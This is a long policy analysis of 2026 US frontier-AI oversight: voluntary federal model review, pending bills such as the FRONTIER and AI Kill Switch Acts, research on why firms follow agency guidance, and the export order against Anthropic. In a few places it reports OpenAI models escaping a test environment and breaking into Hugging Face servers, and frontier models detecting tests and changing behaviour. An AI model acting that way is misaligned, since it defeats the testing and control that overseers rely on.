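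The letter may ask for slightly too much, since a sufficiently detailed standard could reveal the threshold. Naming the companies that have a copy of an unreleased model could also help a spy who wanted to steal it. Neither worry applies to publishing the criteria for choosing partners, the length of a review or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the situation to banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison works well because bank regulators publish their rules but keep their findings about individual banks confidential.

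Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy makes the testing worse. In July, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two independent evaluation groups published their own analysis the same day. Those groups can't find out whether the government tests for the same failure. The example suggests that a good deal can be made public, but it doesn't show that everything should be, because an account of a past attack is safer to publish than a list of current tests.

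Urgency justifies the June order better than it justifies the secrecy that followed. The president gave agencies 60 days to write the framework, and by August they had time to brief selected companies on it. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried companies outside the briefing wouldn't volunteer, because they didn't know enough about the framework. A voluntary arrangement also doesn't have to be secret. The White House and leading developers released the text of their September accord, so outsiders such as Londono could assess it.

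### What the critics would do instead

The critics on the left and right agree that officials shouldn't decide case by case, on undisclosed terms, who may release a model. Some investors in the industry agree. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

The Pacific Legal Foundation's main remedy, notice and comment, doesn't fit the problem very well. It could apply to a seven-page framework, but a private request to delay one launch gives the public nothing to comment on.

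The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and perhaps give the president temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose what they had done, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. These checks would apply whatever legal authority the president used, including export controls. Developers could well end up more regulated than they are now. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) likewise says that frontier models should undergo rigorous safety and security testing.

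Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen strict liability, with rules that start on 9 December. Under liability, officials don't manage a secret list or approve launches. It works less well if victims can't trace a cyberattack to a particular model, or if the damage is more than the developer can pay.

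Sacks doesn't reject every statute. In October he wrote that some ideas in a safety bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that its threshold, 10²⁵ computing operations, would eventually cover much smaller firms. But he would still let the developer of another model like Mythos decide whether to release it and face lawsuits if the release went wrong, whereas the Center for American Progress would let the president hold the model back for a while and defend that decision in court.

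## The case that powerful AI needs statutes

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to legislate partly so that officials can't abuse their power over developers. Other supporters of a statute worry more about the developers. They accept that companies follow guidance when doing so requires little sacrifice, but doubt that companies will follow non-binding advice to delay, withhold or switch off a model.

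Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for overseeing AI, including American regulation of medical devices and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost thought the commitments had the weakest design of the six, although in practice they govern the most capable systems. These are one person's judgements. Rost also allows that the commitments may be weak because companies designed them that way, not because advanced models are especially hard to govern. That explanation would strengthen the case for a statute, because Congress can fix a bad design much more easily than it can fix the technology.

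### Competitive pressure

Suppose a NIST-recommended test shows that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, and better safeguards would take three months. A developer far ahead of its rivals can probably delay the release without much harm. One that is level with its rivals, or short of money, could lose customers and investors by waiting, so it has the most reason to ignore the advice.

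The problem remains even if every developer would like everyone to wait. A developer that expects its rivals to wait can take their customers by releasing first. If it expects them to release, it loses sales by waiting and the public is still exposed, so releasing is the better choice for it either way. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A binding rule with a large enough penalty removes the advantage of going first, so a developer could sincerely ask for a law that restricts it. Anthropic called in June 2026 for a statutory process for blocking unsafe deployments, and by October it had drafted the safety bill that Sacks criticised.

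Partial compliance also helps less here than in most fields. A river gets much cleaner if five out of six factories stop polluting it, but if five out of six developers withhold a model that could help somebody start an epidemic and the sixth releases one, most of the danger remains. Suppose each of the six independently has a 90 per cent chance of following an expensive recommendation. The chance that all six follow it is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, so there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one doesn't. Even at 99 per cent each, that chance is about 6 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and real developers watch one another. If they tended to make the same choice, the 47 per cent would fall, but not below 10 per cent, the chance that any given developer doesn't comply.

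The argument is weaker when the defecting developer is behind the leaders, because by the time it releases a model that is good at hacking, defenders may have spent months using the leaders' models to patch their software. This head start helps much less against a pathogen, for which there may be no equivalent fix.

This argument also counts slightly against statutes, because the defector could be foreign. An American statute does little about a company that has no business in the United States and publishes its model from abroad, and Sacks estimates that Chinese developers are only months behind. A statute would still reduce the number of possible defectors.

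### No penalty, no disclosure, no outside enforcement

A company that departs from the voluntary review framework faces no legally enforceable punishment, as Liu points out, so only public scrutiny and its own reputation hold it to the process. But scrutiny requires information, and guidance creates no duty to disclose any. Within days of Executive Order 14409, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Outsiders such as rivals, state attorneys general and people harmed by a model also can't sue a developer merely for ignoring a recommendation.

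Medical device manufacturers have to show the Food and Drug Administration that a device is safe and effective, and the agency can order a recall or withdraw permission to sell it. Rost rated this regime strong on accountability. But most of the more than 1,250 AI devices authorised by early 2025 were narrow systems that reviewers could still assess. Frontier models, by contrast, sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A statute can force a developer to hand over its test results, but they will be of little use if the model behaves differently after release.

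### Legislating now or after a trial

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to pass his shutdown bill this year because AI agents are already hacking companies, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office. TechRepublic reports in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* that lawmakers cite the July incident, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment, as evidence that voluntary commitments aren't enough.

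Liu would treat the voluntary review as a trial and then have Congress enact what works, partly because an AI bill can go out of date before it leaves committee. Liu doesn't expect legislation to follow automatically. A voluntary cybersecurity framework became binding because the government could impose it on its own agencies and contractors. But no one in Congress sponsored a set of privacy principles from the Obama years.

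Congress can't learn much from the trial while it is secret, which is a serious flaw. De Mooy fears that the review will become the permanent system before anyone outside government has had a say in it. A trial with volunteers also can't show how unwilling developers would behave, and they are the reason for having a statute. It can show how long a review takes, what it costs and which tests find real problems. The trial therefore justifies leaving the choice of tests open, but gives little reason to delay the duty to be tested. Congress could enact that duty now and let an agency choose the tests later, which is roughly what the main bills would do.

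### The proposals in Congress

The broadest proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June as a 269-page discussion draft, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would make frontier developers use outside verifiers and suspend state AI laws for three years. One safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another safety group supported requiring verifiers in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, while NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

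Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act as part of that draft and introduced it separately on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. They would choose their own risk thresholds, as they do under NIST's framework. But the very largest developers would also need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

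The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes how the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. The proposal would meet many of the objections to the June order against Anthropic, so people who fear either officials or developers could vote for it.

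The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a narrower aim. It would require companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from a covered system to keep the ability to stop it, cut off its users or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after a covered incident, such as an accident that kills at least ten people or a loss of control that hurts nobody. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI could argue that the July incident doesn't count because it started in a test, and the department would reply that breaking into another company's servers isn't structured testing. Congress should probably settle whether such incidents are covered before passing the bill.

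*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more demanding proposals from early December: a revised FRONTIER Act and the new SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, a clause aimed at statutes in California, New York and Illinois. A weak federal law with that clause could have left developers with fewer obligations than before.

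Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles instead of a bill. Under these principles, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write enforceable safety standards, and developers couldn't release a covered model until an independent auditor confirmed that it met the standards.

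| Proposal | Main duty on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Submit to outside verification | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Publish and follow a catastrophic-risk plan, with audits | Introduced in July, since revised |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Keep the ability to shut a model down | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Submit models to government evaluation | New discussion draft |
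| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | New Senate bill |
| Cantwell's framework | Pass an independent audit before release | Outline from October |

The proposals differ most in what happens when the government is slow. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer couldn't release a model until it was approved, so a backlog would delay every model in it. De Mooy instead proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Anyone who thinks one bad release could be catastrophic should prefer the MONITOR Act's rule, though under it an understaffed office could delay a harmless model for months.

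The penalties may also be too small to outweigh the competitive gain from breaking the rules. The July FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. Its top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue over three years, about $1.7 billion a year. A single violation lasting a month would cost the smallest company in that tier at most $30 million, less than 2 per cent of a year's revenue. A month's lead over a rival could easily be worth more. Courts could also order the company to comply, which may matter more than the fine. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

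### Whether a statute would go out of date

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, names no particular test. This seems intended to address the concern of defenders of guidance, who expect Congress to write today's tests into law and leave them there. Under the bill, officials would review the rules for risk plans every year. Verifiers would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and could lose their licences if the methods became obsolete.

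The computing threshold is less flexible, because the bill lets officials raise it but not lower it. If a dangerous model becomes possible with 10²⁵ operations, they will have to go back to Congress. Like the threshold in Commerce's 2024 proposal, it can also miss a capable model that took less computation. De Mooy notes that further training can change what a model does at little extra cost, though the bill does count later training towards the total. The Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness, since it covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and $100 million buys more computing as prices fall. But the department would have to update that definition every year.

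Delay is also a problem after enactment. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to finish three sets of rules through notice and comment, and the Kill Switch Act gives them 90 days for its main rule, though major rules usually take years. Officials could easily miss these deadlines, leaving developers with little besides guidance to follow until the rules are finished.

### A stalled Congress

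Congress hasn't passed any of these proposals. House committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bipartisan talks in the Senate stalled later that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A November *New York Times* report, summarized in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), attributes the delay to the slow pace of legislating and rivalry between committees. The president also still opposed regulation in September (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*), and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

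Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. They may find it easier then. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. People who want guardrails could still disagree about every bill in the table.

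The delay leaves guidance as the only federal option for now, though it doesn't refute the argument for a statute. The executive branch can also move much faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the first compliance audits wouldn't be due until a year after enactment. Supporters of a statute would ask what happens to a developer that misses the December deadline.

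Even if a bill passed, agencies would still have plenty of guidance to write. The Kill Switch Act directs the department to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down within 180 days, three months after the binding rule they explain how to meet is due. The FRONTIER Act requires risk plans to draw on widely accepted best practices but doesn't list any. A developer or verifier looking for an accepted way to measure whether a model helps novices make a pathogen would probably start with NIST's uplift draft.

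## Why companies follow documents that do not bind them

Supporters of a statute expect developers to ignore guidance that costs them money. Critics who see guidance as regulation without law think companies are too frightened to ignore it. Both could be right about different agencies. Companies may also follow a document because it saves them work or because their own staff agree with it. The best evidence on where each reason matters comes from industries that agencies have regulated for decades.

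### Parrillo's interviews

*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) reports a study done for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people about guidance between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. Nearly half worked in industry, about a quarter were career officials, and most of the rest came from advocacy groups and unions. The interviews covered eight fields of regulation, including drugs, banking, aviation and workplace safety.

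Parrillo asked the Conference's contacts who knew about guidance from experience, then asked the people they named for more names, and so on. Parrillo followed these referrals furthest for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so nearly half of the interviewees were experts on one of the two.

The interviews showed that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but not in every field. The pressure comes mostly from the way Congress designed each regulatory scheme, and officials seldom create it deliberately. This contradicts Robert Anthony's 1992 article, the most cited on the subject, which argued that agencies often meant to coerce companies while pretending otherwise.

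Asking well-connected people for names is a good way to find people who know how guidance works, but it doesn't produce a representative sample, so the study can't show what share of companies follow a typical document. Of the 100 interviewees outside government, 58 had once worked for an agency, which may have made them more inclined to see officials as well-meaning. Industry lawyers also have some reason to stress how little choice their clients have.

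Interviews are also better evidence of what companies fear than of what agencies do. Several FDA specialists said companies worried that a dispute with the agency would hurt their next application, but the specialists thought this worry was overblown. Even so, a company with a mistaken fear will comply just as readily as one with an accurate fear. I trust the findings most where people with opposed interests agreed.

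Public Citizen usually wants the FDA to be tougher, but its health researchers largely agreed with industry lawyers that the agency has the most power over a company before it approves the company's product.

### Approvals and delay

Guidance can be both coercive and convenient for the companies that follow it. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the studies needed for approval may cost $100 million. If the agency rejects a study's design, the company may have to start again. One former senior official gave applicants two rules: "first, find out what FDA wants", then do it without arguing. Companies follow guidance on these studies almost without exception, even when the FDA has published only a draft. The same official thought they should be grateful for the guidance because they could learn from it what the agency would reject before they spent the money.

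According to Parrillo, the pressure to follow guidance grows with the value of the approval, the vagueness of the criteria, the cost of applying again and the agency's freedom to delay. The prospect of delay alone can be enough to make a company comply. Carmakers need the EPA to certify the emissions of each new car, and a year's wait can let a competitor get ahead. A paper mill renewing its air permit can argue much harder with the EPA, because its old permit stays in force until the agency decides. Pesticide makers do what the EPA asks until it registers their product, after which they can politely refuse.

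No federal agency licenses frontier models, so a developer is in much the same legal position as the pesticide maker after registration and already has the right to release its model. If it joins the voluntary review, it accepts a delay even though it doesn't need the permission that leads a drug company to tolerate one. Parrillo's findings fit frontier AI least well here, and the MONITOR Act would remove this difference by requiring approval before release. For now, the closest substitute is an export licence, which the Commerce Department can suddenly require by letter. A developer that thinks it may need one has some reason to stay on good terms with the department.

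### Banks and their examiners

Banks follow guidance partly because the same regulators examine them repeatedly. Each agency that supervises a bank usually examines it every one to three years, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year. Examiners can read internal documents and interview employees. A bad report may lower the bank's confidential rating, which can make it harder to open branches or merge with another bank.

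Banking rules are so complicated that every bank breaks some of them. Following guidance helps a bank earn its examiners' trust, so that they treat a violation as an honest mistake. A former senior Federal Reserve official told Parrillo that a bank should never tell an examiner that a document is only guidance. Another interviewee recalled an examiner who criticised a bank based on an article he had written for a Federal Reserve magazine. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank didn't want a fight.

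Banks are less willing to go along with their regulators when more money is at stake. A former consultant in consumer finance thought a bank wouldn't antagonise its regulator over a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might over one worth $100 million.

Some statistical evidence suggests that a good reputation with regulators helps companies. Parrillo cites a study of environmental permits in six states between 1990 and 1998, which found that companies with fewer past violations got their permits faster, controlling for other factors. Well-run companies may also file better applications, and this explanation is hard to rule out.

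The model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011 shows how people can come to treat a non-binding document like a rule. Here a "model" is usually a statistical tool, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will repay. Coleman, Stapleton and Naimon (2026), in *What Model Risk Guidance Update Means For Banks*, write that the guidance "had governed" banks' practices since 2011, wording lawyers would normally use for a rule. In *Model Risk Management* (2025), the OCC reminded community banks that they could decide how often to validate their models, and said its guidance shouldn't be read as requiring validation every year. Presumably some banks or examiners had been reading it that way.

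In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. A footnote adds that regulators may still act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk, and the rest of the document describes sound practice. An examiner can therefore still criticise a bank that ignores the guidance by calling much the same conduct unsafe or unsound, so a cautious bank will probably keep following most of the guidance.

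The April guidance left out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators called "novel and rapidly evolving". They planned to ask the public about banks' use of both, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to sort out the problems themselves. Companies sometimes want more guidance, because without it they have to guess what an examiner will accept.

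The OCC partly filled the gap in November with its framework for examiners. It advises them to judge a use of AI by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Nine days after its release, the law firm Morrison Foerster reviewed it for clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), which repeated the disclaimers, then pointed out that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider.

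Frontier developers have no examiners of this kind. CAISSI tests their models repeatedly, so its staff and theirs get to know each other, but it can't lower a developer's rating or stop it from expanding. Developers also don't face so many federal rules that they are bound to break some, so they have less need of an official's forgiveness. A good relationship with CAISSI is worth more if officials at other agencies listen to it. Bank regulators help one another in this way. One of Parrillo's interviewees described how the OCC refused to let a bank grow until it settled a dispute with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Whether the export bureau would do the same for CAISSI is unknown, but a developer may not want to take the risk.

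### Staff who see compliance as their job

Employees of the same company can view agency guidance differently. In drug companies, regulatory affairs staff deal with the FDA, and most of them trained in science or engineering. Lawyers told Parrillo that these employees see a disagreement with the agency as a failure, while lawyers see it as a normal way to settle a question. Many other industries employ compliance officers, who turn agency documents into internal policy and often don't care whether a document is a rule or guidance. One health-care lawyer who spoke to a group of compliance officers found they were surprised that anyone would question whether an agency had followed the right procedure.

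Smaller companies sometimes follow guidance because the contractors they hire follow it. For example, many doctors' practices pay a billing company to handle Medicare claims. The billing company learns the guidance and follows it, and the doctors may never know that they had a choice.

Frontier developers employ safety researchers and policy staff, who may push for a recommended test because they think it is a good one, which would be sincere compliance. Guidance could still help them by giving them an official document to show colleagues who want to release sooner. These employees probably have less power than a bank's compliance department, since prosecutors and regulators spent decades pressing companies to build such departments. The outside auditors whom the White House's SI Force wants developers to hire by 31 December could strengthen their position. Auditors need criteria to audit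 against, and a NIST document is an obvious choice.

### The risk of punishment

An executive at a drug manufacturer told Parrillo that the company multiplies the probability of enforcement by the damage it would cause, and weighs the result against the benefit of departing from guidance. The damage includes more than the penalty, because even a company that expects to win has to pay lawyers and take senior staff away from their work.

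Bad publicity can cost a company more than the penalties and damages it later pays, depending on who was hurt. The share price studies that Parrillo reviews find this for companies accused of harming their own customers or investors. In accounting fraud cases, the loss in share value was about seven times as large as those payments. Companies accused of harming strangers, as most polluters are, suffer no such extra loss. If the same holds for AI, investors would punish a developer heavily for leaking its customers' data and more lightly for releasing a model that helps somebody attack a hospital. A large enough disaster would surely be an exception, but the finding is a reason not to rely on reputation to prevent the dangers that worry people most.

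Where punishment is unlikely, companies often ignore guidance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has so few inspectors that it could visit the average employer only about once a century, and its fines are often between $3,000 and $5,000. A former OSHA official said the average construction company or manufacturer followed the agency's guidance "not at all". Large companies gave it more attention, but their safety departments sometimes knew more than the agency and found its advice frustrating.

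NIST's recommendations to frontier developers resemble OSHA's guidance more than the FDA's. NIST does not approve products or punish companies, and developers know their own models better than any official does. Based on this comparison alone, one would expect NIST's guidance to have little effect on expensive decisions.

David Vladeck, who once ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, said that guidance had helped to restore a standard reputable advertisers already accepted, but that the commission needed a binding rule to move them to a higher one. The same may be true of frontier AI companies.

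### Why officials apply guidance rigidly

In principle, a company that dislikes guidance can ask for an exception. Guidance is much less coercive if officials consider such requests with an open mind. Parrillo found that they sometimes don't, usually for reasons that have little to do with a wish to dominate.

When an agency excuses one company from its guidance, competitors that followed the guidance at some expense complain and ask for the same treatment. Journalists and members of Congress may suspect favouritism. Each request takes time to study, and many agencies want approval from senior officials, who have the least time and know the least about the details. Companies also hesitate to go over the head of the official who refused them, since they will have to deal with that person again. Some staff don't understand the difference between guidance and a rule, which isn't obvious to non-lawyers.

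Sometimes officials refuse simply because they are convinced the guidance is right. Parrillo finds this the hardest reason to defend, because an agency that has made up its mind should make a rule through notice and comment.

Parrillo proposes that an agency explain each exception in writing and offer it to everyone in the same position. This would answer the charge of favouritism, but it takes staff and money. The government could probably afford it for model reviews, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. But it wouldn't work while the terms are secret, because a rival that doesn't know the normal terms can't tell whether an exception was fair. NIST's testing advice doesn't need this system, since a developer that wants an exception can decline to follow the advice.

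### What the numbers show

Parrillo's view that officials mostly act in good faith has some quantitative support. Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, counted guidance documents and legislative rules at five agencies, including the EPA and the FDA, between 1996 and 2006. If agency leaders used guidance to avoid rulemaking, they would probably have relied on it more as a presidency neared its end. But the ratio of guidance documents to rules was 3.5 in a president's first year, rose to 11.4 in the third and fell to 2.3 in the eighth.

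This evidence is weaker than it looks. Given the dates, the first three years must come from George H. W. Bush's presidency and the last two from Bill Clinton's, so some of the fall may reflect differences between the two administrations.

Raso also expected strategic agencies to use more guidance when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. The ratio averaged 9.4 in those years and 7.0 in the others, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Agencies that faced more congressional hearings issued relatively less guidance (a correlation of −0.22), whereas agencies trying to avoid Congress should have issued more. Raso admits that hearings are a poor measure of hostility, because Congress may hold them in response to a major new rule. Raso examined the more important documents separately, found a similar result, and concluded that agencies don't frequently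 use guidance to avoid rulemaking.

Haeder and Yackee (2020), in *Policies that Bind?*, drew on a survey about 41 FDA policies, 20 made through notice and comment and 21 through guidance. They mainly concluded that the subject needs more quantitative research. Even counting guidance documents is difficult because, as Yackee points out in *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance*, agencies keep no archive of their past guidance.

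Raso measured what agencies issue, not whether companies follow it. Neither Raso's data nor Parrillo's interviews cover AI developers or the officials who deal with them in 2026, so good faith at the EPA twenty years ago is only modest evidence of good faith at the White House now.

### The levers over frontier developers

Parrillo's reasons apply weakly to frontier AI if one considers only the agency that wrote the guidance, but they apply better once one includes everything else the government can do to a developer.

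| Lever | Who holds it | What a developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Export orders | The export bureau | Foreign customers, or a model's public release |
| Federal contracts | The White House budget office and agencies that buy AI | Government sales |
| Approvals for other business, such as a merger | Various agencies | Time, or the deal itself |
| Early information and access | Officials who run the voluntary review | A briefing that its rivals get |
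| Examination of customers | Bank regulators | Sales to banks |
| Lawsuits under general consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission | Legal costs and customers' trust |
| A future statute or rule | Congress and agencies | Influence over what the law requires |

The last of these can work without any threat. Makers of antibiotics for farm animals changed their claims about growth after the FDA issued guidance, partly because they expected a binding requirement to follow, according to one of Parrillo's interviewees. They also had other products waiting for FDA approval, which made them more willing to cooperate on the growth claims. A developer with federal contracts or foreign customers may reason the same way about a request from CAISI.

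However, the threat of a penalty works only if companies believe officials would impose it. The Department of Health and Human Services excludes some 3,000 to 4,000 people and companies a year from programmes such as Medicare, so health-care companies take the threat of exclusion seriously. Other penalties are so drastic that officials don't dare use them. Before June 2026, a developer might reasonably have thought that shutting down a popular model was one of these.

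### An invented example

Suppose officials invite a developer to put its new model through a 30-day review. The figures here are invented. The delay would cost the developer $60 million, or $2 million a day. Officials can also shut down the developer's models. An 18-day shutdown would cost $900 million, or $50 million a day, because it would cut off existing customers as well as new ones.

The developer suspects that a shutdown would be more likely if it refused the review, though nobody has made a threat. Joining the review costs $60 million for certain. On average, it saves $900 million multiplied by the increase in shutdown risk that refusal would bring. Joining therefore saves money on average if refusal raises the risk by more than 60/900, or about 6.7 percentage points.

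A developer that put the risk of a shutdown at 2 per cent if it joined and 10 per cent if it refused would join, since avoiding the extra 8 points is worth $72 million. If it thought the risk was 30 per cent either way, perhaps because the model really was dangerous, it would gain nothing by joining. The decision depends less on the total risk than on whether officials seem to treat companies differently for refusing.

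An observer would see a developer volunteer and officials do nothing. If all developers made the same calculation, officials would never have to use their power, and the public record would look the same as if every developer had found the review helpful.

The review might also save the developer money. If the reviewers found security holes that would have cost it $25 million, the net cost of joining would fall to $35 million and the threshold to about 3.9 percentage points. The developer could then truthfully say in public that the review was useful, and in private that it wouldn't have joined without the fear of a shutdown. If the review saved it more than $60 million, it would join even without that fear.

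Real developers can't know these probabilities, so they guess from how officials have behaved. An official who shuts down one company's model, even for a good reason, may raise every other company's guess. Those guesses may fall again if companies that refuse go unharmed for years. A company that refused and was left alone would be better evidence than anything a developer says about its motives, as would one that joined although it had no federal contracts, few foreign customers and little else for officials to take away.

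## Was federal model review voluntary in 2026?

A developer deciding in late 2026 whether to join a federal review could look to two examples from June. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and Anthropic was legally required to comply. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model, and OpenAI agreed, though it could legally have refused. The argument over whether review was voluntary is mostly about why OpenAI agreed.

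### The cancelled signing and the order of 2 June

Federal testing was expanding before the president signed anything. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. At about the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. The model could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help, and 50 organisations were already using it to patch their own software. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

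The president planned to sign an order on 21 May setting up a formal process. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that the White House invited the heads of five companies to the Oval Office for the signing, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Sacks's phone call was one reason for the cancellation. The president told reporters he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president had urged him to make testing mandatory.

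The draft order would have made review voluntary, though press accounts disagreed about this. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* warned, from leaked descriptions, that developers "could be forced" to hand over their models. The full text, which Gizmodo published in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement in exactly the words that the president later signed. The signed order's main change to the review was to cut its maximum length from 90 days to 30.

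The president signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June without a ceremony. The White House posted that day, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", as Fortune (2026) reported.

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified measure of how good a model is at hacking, with a threshold above which the director of the NSA would designate the model a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will get it early.

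The 30-day period in the order comes before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe it instead as a period before public release.

The president wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the clause doesn't forbid agencies to restrict a model under another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

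### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with safeguards meant to stop the public from using it for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company spent the weeks before launch testing those safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations.

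Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which a person close to Anthropic says the government had approved the release. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* relays a similar claim from an Axios source. Both claims seem to come from Anthropic's side, perhaps from the same person, and Anthropic's statement mentions testing but no approval. If the claim is true, Anthropic did roughly what developers would later be asked to do under the voluntary review, and had to pull the model three days after launch.

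Officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to Daily Sabah. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain them. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply. This was an is-informed letter and therefore a binding order, though a customer has challenged its legality in court.

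The letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It didn't bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone.

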